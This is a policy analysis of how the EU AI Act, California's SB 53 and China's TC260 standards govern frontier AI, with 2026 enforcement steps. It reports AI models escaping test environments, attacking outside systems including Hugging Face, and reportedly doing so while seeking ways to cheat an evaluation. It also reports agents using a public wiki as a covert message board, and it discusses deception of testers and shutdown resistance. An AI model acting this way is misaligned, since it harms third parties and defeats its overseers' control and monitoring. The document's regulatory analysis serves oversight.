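In 2026, EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm WSGR notes that the package did not change the start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The duties in Article 55 also stayed in place.

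### Enforcement since August 2026

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information and was considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not fined any developer under these powers or announced a formal decision against one.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 10 August | Detailed rules on model evaluations and fining procedures enter into force |
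| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman publicly raises the possibility of recalling models |
| 9 October | News agencies report that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic; the scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
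| November | Reports emerge of further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

The August rules prepared for stronger enforcement. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes how the Commission gains access to models, selects experts and opens proceedings, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblower channels are useful because employees may know about an incident or a skipped test long before a regulator does.

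*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received the AI Office's first requests for information. Some questions covered safety and security, and others covered copyright and transparency. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Cornelißen writes that the requests mainly went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so the first round was partly a way to find out who was prepared.

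The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic arose from accidents during the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

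In September, another incident tested the reporting duty. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said OpenAI had filed a report on the incident, but the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen notes that the date matters because OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew of the episode weeks before the company confirmed it. If the report was late, the Commission would have a fairly simple case, since it could compare two dates without judging the quality of any safety measure.

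Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests do not show that the Commission had used its power to compel access. Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

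OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's accidents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use.

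The Commission's later questions were more specific. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

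### Whether Article 55 covers accidents during testing

The two companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the summer accidents, because both happened during tests and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Commission can act on them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of the new powers.

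The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from the development of a model, and that those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that an exception for models built into a company's own systems and used purely internally does not extend to models with systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources said the accidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

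If a company was testing a version that it already offered in the EU, it would struggle to describe the work as pre-release testing. Its case would be much stronger if the model had never been released. The Commission might then have to argue that weak containment also showed that the company had failed to manage the risks of its released models. A narrow reading of the Act would leave a serious gap, because a model that escapes during testing can damage outside systems whether or not it is on sale.

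### Is "mitigate" too vague to enforce?

The word "mitigate" in Article 55 does not specify how safe a model must be. A developer accused of breaking the article could argue that it had identified and reduced a risk, and that the Act required nothing more. It could also argue that a regulator should not fine a company for missing a standard nobody had set in advance. This objection is serious because EU law requires rules that carry penalties to be reasonably predictable.

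The Commission can assess a company that signed the Code partly against the company's own documents. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could attack hospital networks unless certain safeguards were working. If its tests found that ability and it released the model without the safeguards, the Commission could compare the release with the promise. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but the developer could no longer use the Code to show that it had complied with Article 55.

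The Commission's power to evaluate models is another answer, and it also applies to companies that did not sign the Code. If the Commission's own tests showed that users could easily bypass a model's refusals to help with a nerve agent, the Commission could require the developer to fix that weakness. The developer would then know what it had to do, and ignoring the demand would be a separate ground for a fine. EU competition law uses similarly open language. The treaties prohibit "abuse" of a dominant position without fully defining it, and decades of decisions and judgments have made the term more precise.

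These answers depend on the Commission being able to check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

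The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to reduce systemic risks, also suggests that it will start with easier cases. Its first fine under that law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and researchers' lack of access to data. None of these required the Commission to decide how much risk reduction was enough. The first fine under the AI Act may likewise be for a late incident report or a misleading answer, which would be easier to prove than inadequate mitigation.

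## California's SB 53

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, so a developer that breaks its framework violates California law. The law does not set a level of safety that AI models must meet.

### Who the law covers

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply, although neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

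The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that their models might need further legislation.

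Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, because more efficient training methods can let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold, but SB 53 gives no California agency this power. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

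### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
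- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

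Under these limits, if a model escaped its developer's control and caused $200 million in damage without hurting anyone, the event would not be a catastrophe under SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

### What developers must publish and report

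| Duty | Who has it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk results from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
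| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and its use of outside assessors. The developer does not have to hire outside assessors and can comply by truthfully describing an approach that relies on its own staff.

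The transparency report includes basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of any outside involvement. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical report that many companies already publish with a new model. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the removed text for five years.

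The quarterly summaries cover models that employees use inside the company. Such a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, for example if it gets around the company's monitoring. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request, but the state will know what the company concluded.

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or bodily injury
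- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

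SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. This gap is serious because SB 53 leaves many dangerous choices legal.

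### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and a separate section sets a penalty for failing to follow it. If a company promises not to release a model that can attack hospital networks until outside testers have checked its safeguards, then releases one without the check, the Attorney General can sue. A competitor that never made the promise could release an equally dangerous model, with the same safeguards, without breaking this part of the law.

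Ambitious promises therefore carry more legal risk, and vague ones are harder to enforce. The first public accusation under SB 53 centered on this problem. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

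OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. It also questioned whether OpenAI could prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

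A court in such a case would first have to decide what the company had promised. A company that had honestly misread its own framework could invoke the good-faith exemption if accused of making a misleading statement. But the exemption does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so the Attorney General could still argue that the release itself was a breach.

### Weak frameworks and later changes

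*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This probably goes too far. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General could argue that a document without any protocols does not qualify. A company could still satisfy the definition with a few undemanding protocols. No agency approves the document, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that a court could use to reject a safeguard as too weak.

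ARI also points out that a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and the law sets no test for the justification. The 30-day period also means that a company might weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that the published version remains binding until the company publicly replaces it, but the statute does not settle the point.

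Developers also face pressure from outside SB 53 to avoid weak frameworks. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare successive versions, and a developer that removed a safeguard just before a release would have to explain why. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also keep a framework that meets the code's requirements, so a much weaker document for California would prompt questions from EU regulators.

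A more serious weakness is that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, as ARI notes. The Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run, its public documents might look the same as if it had run the test.

### Penalties and the right to sue

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.law, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to follow its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement or fails to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

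For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.005% of revenue. The maximum fine for breaching Article 55 of the EU AI Act would be 3%, or 600 times as much. Several violations could raise the California total, but the statute does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, with $100 million in revenue, must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. These duties are legally valid but hard to enforce, although the state might be able to use other laws. Whistleblowers can sue an employer that retaliates against them without relying on the Attorney General, and the employer may have to pay their legal fees.

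SB 53 could make federal guidance binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. A developer that does so but fails to meet the federal standards violates SB 53, even if the guidance itself carries no penalty.

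### The vetoed alternative, SB 1047

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have imposed substantive duties beginning before a developer trained a covered model. According to the official digest on LegiPlex, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut the model down completely, adopt a written safety protocol, and give the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol. Lawfare, a legal publication, adds that the bill included mandatory outside audits and liability for catastrophic harm.

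Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, in September 2024. According to Lawfare, he shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but argued that the bill would restrict all applications of frontier AI and did not fit the pace of technical change. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and SB 53 followed their report. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

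Lawmakers softened SB 53 further before it passed. CSIS reports that they added a duty to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says the law was weakened because of technology industry lobbying. OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against SB 53.

SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a reckless decision before anyone was hurt. Its shutdown duty closely resembled the "circuit breakers" that TC260 recommends in China. CSIS compares newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, none of which includes a shutdown duty.

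### Enforcement in 2026

Major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them to. The legislature acknowledged this in the statute but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, predates SB 53, but from January 2026 the company risked a penalty for breaking it.

In the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

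The statutory definitions help explain this. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to qualify. The deception category might have been a better fit, but it requires both deception aimed at the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk. Pho reports that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted to add substantive duties for developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said competitors might not be able to absorb such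 costs as easily. The changes could help OpenAI commercially, but the Hugging Face attack gave the state a good reason to adopt them.

OpenAI had also paused some internal work on its Astra model that month, after the model reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A company that ignores a threshold in its framework risks a penalty under SB 53, so the law may have contributed to the pause. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, which was reason enough to stop and improve security.

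Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

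In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The claims include public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

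Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine that lets a court order the responsible party to stop or repair harm to the community at large. SB 53 still allows such claims because its duties add to those under other laws. If California wins on public nuisance, the judgment will rest on general law that applies whether or not a company has published a framework. The allegation of deceptive safety claims is closer to SB 53's ban on false statements. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

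### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 say lawmakers should not fix detailed rules for a technology they do not yet understand. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. One of Ziosi's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 follows, so the paper's favourable verdict comes partly from someone who helped shape the approach.

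Other states have copied the approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes "overwhelming convergence" between it and SB 53. ARI had presented an earlier version of the New York bill as a stronger alternative because it would have barred releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Illinois went further than California on verification with SB 315, which, according to CSIS, makes outside evaluation mandatory.

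ARI replies that, under SB 53, a developer that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have to reduce that risk only if its own framework committed it to do so. ARI accepts that transparency lets independent experts criticise companies, but it also wants minimum standards, outside verification and emergency powers for the government.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the supporters' case, because a law meant to produce evidence of AI risks did not require a report on one of the year's most important incidents. Ziosi also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity for independent assessment.

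On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers had two proposals before them that would go beyond disclosure. The Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend state rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Bonta is sponsoring, would require large developers to report monthly on how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and customer service. Independent reviewers could verify those figures, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the computing power that developers use to build more capable systems. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to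 strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these caps "speed limits".

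## How the Framework turns into technical standards

Chinese regulators can make advice from the Framework binding by writing it into a mandatory national standard. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and TC260 is overseeing the drafting of another for AI agents. No comparable standard appears to exist, even in draft, for some of the most serious dangers in the Framework, such as help with weapons or models that deceive their testers.

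### What the Standardization Law requires

China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, divides national standards into mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T). Article 10 reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, the safety of people and property, national security and the environment. Article 25 forbids companies to make, sell, import or provide anything that fails to meet a mandatory standard. Article 37 leaves penalties to other statutes, including those on product quality and consumer protection.

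A ministry or similar body proposes a mandatory standard, and the Standardization Administration of China approves the project. The ministry then organises the drafting, a public consultation of at least 60 days and a technical review. The State Council, or a body it authorises, approves the final text.

The law only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards, but such a standard can still gain force in several ways:

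- A law or regulation can cite it and require companies to follow it.
- A regulator can test products against it, as the CAC does with GB/T 45654-2025 when it reviews generative AI services.
- A customer can require it in a contract or tender. If a state-owned bank did this when buying an AI agent, it could claim damages from a supplier that fell short, although no regulator could fine the supplier for missing the standard.
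- A company can declare that it follows the standard. Article 27 requires companies to disclose the standards they apply, and Article 36 makes them liable in civil law if their products do not match.

In the notes to its draft practice guide of January 2026, TC260 tells companies to 满足 ("meet") the mandatory labelling standard, but only to 参考 ("refer to") the recommended standards on training data and generative AI services. It also uses 参考 for version 2.0 of the Framework, which it offers as an aid to identifying risks. The guide takes its definitions of "agent", "data poisoning" and "adversarial attack" from version 2.0, so the Framework's vocabulary can enter other documents without its advice becoming compulsory.

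China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Most Chinese national standards are recommended rather than mandatory, so that figure is a poor measure of what companies must do.

### Content labelling

The labelling rules consist of two texts that took effect on 1 September 2025. The labelling measures, issued by the CAC and three other agencies, set out who must label AI-generated content, and the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how they must label it.

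The labelling standard covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in a file's metadata and identify the service that produced it. In an image, the height of a visible label's lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side, so an image of 1,200 by 800 pixels needs lettering at least 40 pixels high. Inspectors can measure this, so the duty is much easier to enforce than the Framework's instruction to ensure human control.

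The standard also strengthens the measures, which rank below a ministry rule and cannot create their own penalties. A service that does not follow the labelling method breaches a mandatory standard as well as the measures, and the Standardization Law forbids companies to provide services that breach mandatory standards.

Sheehan and Singer present labelling as an early example of the Framework turning into standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which mapped the existing and future standards needed to carry out version 1.0 of the Framework, including some on labelling.

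Work on the labelling standards must have started before the Framework came out, so the dates do not support the idea that the Framework caused them. TC260 released version 1.0 of the Framework on 9 September 2024, and the CAC published the draft labelling measures, along with a draft of the mandatory standard, on 14 September. Five days is too short to write a national technical standard. Consultation on the standards plan opened on 26 January 2025, more than four months after the labelling drafts appeared, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”*.

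China had also required some labels since January 2023, when the CAC's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technologies such as deepfakes, took effect. TC260 issued a practice guide on labelling generated content that August. Version 1.0 called for standards on explicit and implicit labels, but by then the work was under way. The Framework probably described a project that the CAC had already decided on. It may have helped to justify the project to other agencies, but labelling would very likely have become mandatory without it.

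### Risk grading

The link between the Framework and the draft standard on risk grading is much clearer. Version 2.0 introduced its five risk grades on 15 September 2025. Ten days later, Sheehan and Singer report, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject. TC260 published the draft on 15 July 2026.

China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a draft standard for developers and operators of AI applications. They would first classify an application by the setting it is used in, the task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then estimate the likelihood and potential harm of each risk and assign one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, ethics, and effects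 on how people think, grouped with wider derivative risks.

An application's overall risk level is the highest level it receives for any type of risk. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. If the system's operator rated the information risks as general but the risk to patients as major, the whole application would be rated major.

China Briefing reports that the draft replaces one of the Framework's grading criteria, how widely people use a system, with the type of task the system performs. Scale of use could still matter when a company estimates the severity of harm.

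The draft grades only applications, which is a more important limit for frontier AI. A company that has trained a very capable model but has not yet built a product with it would have nothing to grade. The EU and California base their thresholds on training, so their duties can begin before anyone builds an application.

Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, summarises the main contents as steps for classification. A grade could have consequences under the practice guide of January 2026, which recommends that every organisation that builds or runs an application have a safety "maturity" level at least as high as the application's risk level. An organisation that falls short should improve or be replaced. In the hospital example, an application at the fourth of five risk levels should have a supplier with at least level four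 maturity, which could exclude many start-ups.

That consequence is still only advice. The grading standard also seems likely to be a recommended one, since the practice guide tells companies to "refer to" it. Its effect would then depend on whether regulators or customers adopt it. TC260 is preparing for such adoption. China Briefing reports that TC260 sought participants in July 2026 to draft AI security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The drafters of the January guide already included two large state-owned banks, as well as technical centres under the health, education and transport authorities. Those authorities could later require the grades in their own sectors.

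The draft may be further along than published timelines suggest, because its consultation probably ended on 13 September 2026. That is exactly 60 days after publication, and a consultation normally lasts about 60 days. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give the end date as 13 September 2027. China Briefing takes the unusual length as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of comments, and Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as still in consultation. If the consultation did end in 2026, the drafters have had the comments since then and could finish the standard in 2027.

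### Agents

The planned standard for AI agents would be mandatory. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) approved the project in a notice dated 27 June 2026. The Q in the project's plan number, 20263116-Q-252, stands for *qiangzhi*, "mandatory".

The CAC, which the notice lists under its Party title, is responsible for the agent standard and has entrusted the work to TC260. The drafters are the state-owned operator China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and CNCERT/CC, which led the drafting of version 2.0 of the Framework. They have 18 months, the longest period for any project in the notice, so the standard is due in late December 2027. Companies usually get time to adapt after publication (almost six months for the labelling standard), so the duties may not begin until 2028.

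In early December 2026 the standard was still in development, so it imposed no requirements on companies. Xinhua reported in July that it would cover agent products and services offered to the public, turn broad "red lines" into requirements that laboratories can test, and give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. This scope would exclude agents that a company uses only internally, so it probably wouldn't cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test.

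Version 3.0 of the Framework came out eleven weeks after this project was approved, so it cannot have prompted the project. TC260 had been working on agent safety since at least the spring. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page report in which TC260 identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Agent safety was also one of six priorities in TC260's 2026 work plan for AI safety standards.

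The appendix on agents in version 3.0 may still influence what the standard contains, since National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is in charge of both. Their subjects overlap considerably. Xinhua's report on the standard mentions leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from what the user intended, all of which version 3.0 also lists as risks. These are everyday security problems that engineers know how to test for. It is unclear whether the drafters will also address an agent that disables its shutdown script or starts a cyberattack on its own.

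Until the standard is ready, companies can work from several voluntary texts. On 1 July 2026, TC260 issued a guide on deploying and using agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as support for individuals and organisations at every stage from assessing an agent to retiring it. Later that month, TC260 published draft security requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

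*热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (Cui, 2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group, launched an industry pact on AI agents in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The signatories promise to develop monitoring and automatic circuit breakers for abnormal behaviour, and to guard against agents that exceed their permissions or escape control. Companies that build agents have thus publicly committed to the circuit breakers that the Framework recommends. However, the pact is self-regulatory and creates no duty that a regulator could enforce.

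Officials may also connect the standard to the procedure for approving AI services. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, notes that China's new national plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents. If the CAC made compliance with the standard a condition of filing, it could keep an unsafe agent off the market without fining anyone. Zhao also points out that the technology, the business models and the division of work between companies are still unsettled. That makes it hard to decide whether the model's developer, the agent's operator or the supplier of a tool should bear a particular duty, and may partly explain the long drafting period.

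### Frontier risks without a standard

The standards plan of January 2025 followed version 1.0, which treated loss of control mainly as a future ethical problem. TC260 has since given priority to agents and set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, which Concordia AI has joined. The table shows how far standards and related guidance covered the Framework's frontier risks by early December 2026.

| Risk in the Framework | Standard in force | Draft or approved project | Other guidance |
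|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exceed their permissions or misuse tools | None known | Mandatory agent standard; draft requirements for interaction | July 2026 guide; industry pact |
| Humans lose control, or a model resists shutdown | None known | Agent standard might cover part of it | Draft practice guide recommends takeover and shutdown controls |
| A model deceives its testers | None known | None known | Description in version 3.0 |
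| AI helps someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | None specific to this risk | None known | Framework's advice on training data |
| An agent launches a cyberattack on its own | None known | Agent standard might cover part of it | Description in version 3.0 |
| Criminals modify open models | None known for the release of weights | None known | Draft practice guide recommends security audits by companies that build on open-source code |
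| AI speeds up its own improvement | None known | None known | Warning in version 3.0 |

The draft practice guide has the strongest recommendations on human control. It recommends that companies plan for one-click takeover, version rollback and emergency shutdown. It also recommends an easy-to-use manual off switch for systems that physically interact with people. If TC260 moved these measures into the agent standard, they would become legal requirements for the products that standard covers.

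Existing guidance offers only indirect protection against the use of AI to develop weapons. The practice guide instructs developers to remove illegal and harmful material from training data, but a chemistry paper that would help someone make a nerve agent may be legal. Version 2.0 of the Framework recommends that developers exclude sensitive data of this kind, but no known standard sets a test for whether they have done so.

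Standards work outside TC260 does not seem to fill the gap. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the industry ministry began building a safety benchmark in July. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories. The standard for generative AI services also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the centre has probably reused that list, which mainly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights.

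Technical limits only partly explain the empty cells. A mandatory standard needs a test that different laboratories can repeat with the same result, and experts do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model is hiding its abilities. Sheehan and Singer call the science of such measurements relatively immature, in China and elsewhere. But a laboratory can check whether a shutdown control works under set conditions, and a standard could require companies to keep that control where the model cannot alter it. The drafters of the agent standard could include such a requirement if the CAC wanted one.

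### Has China moved faster than the United States?

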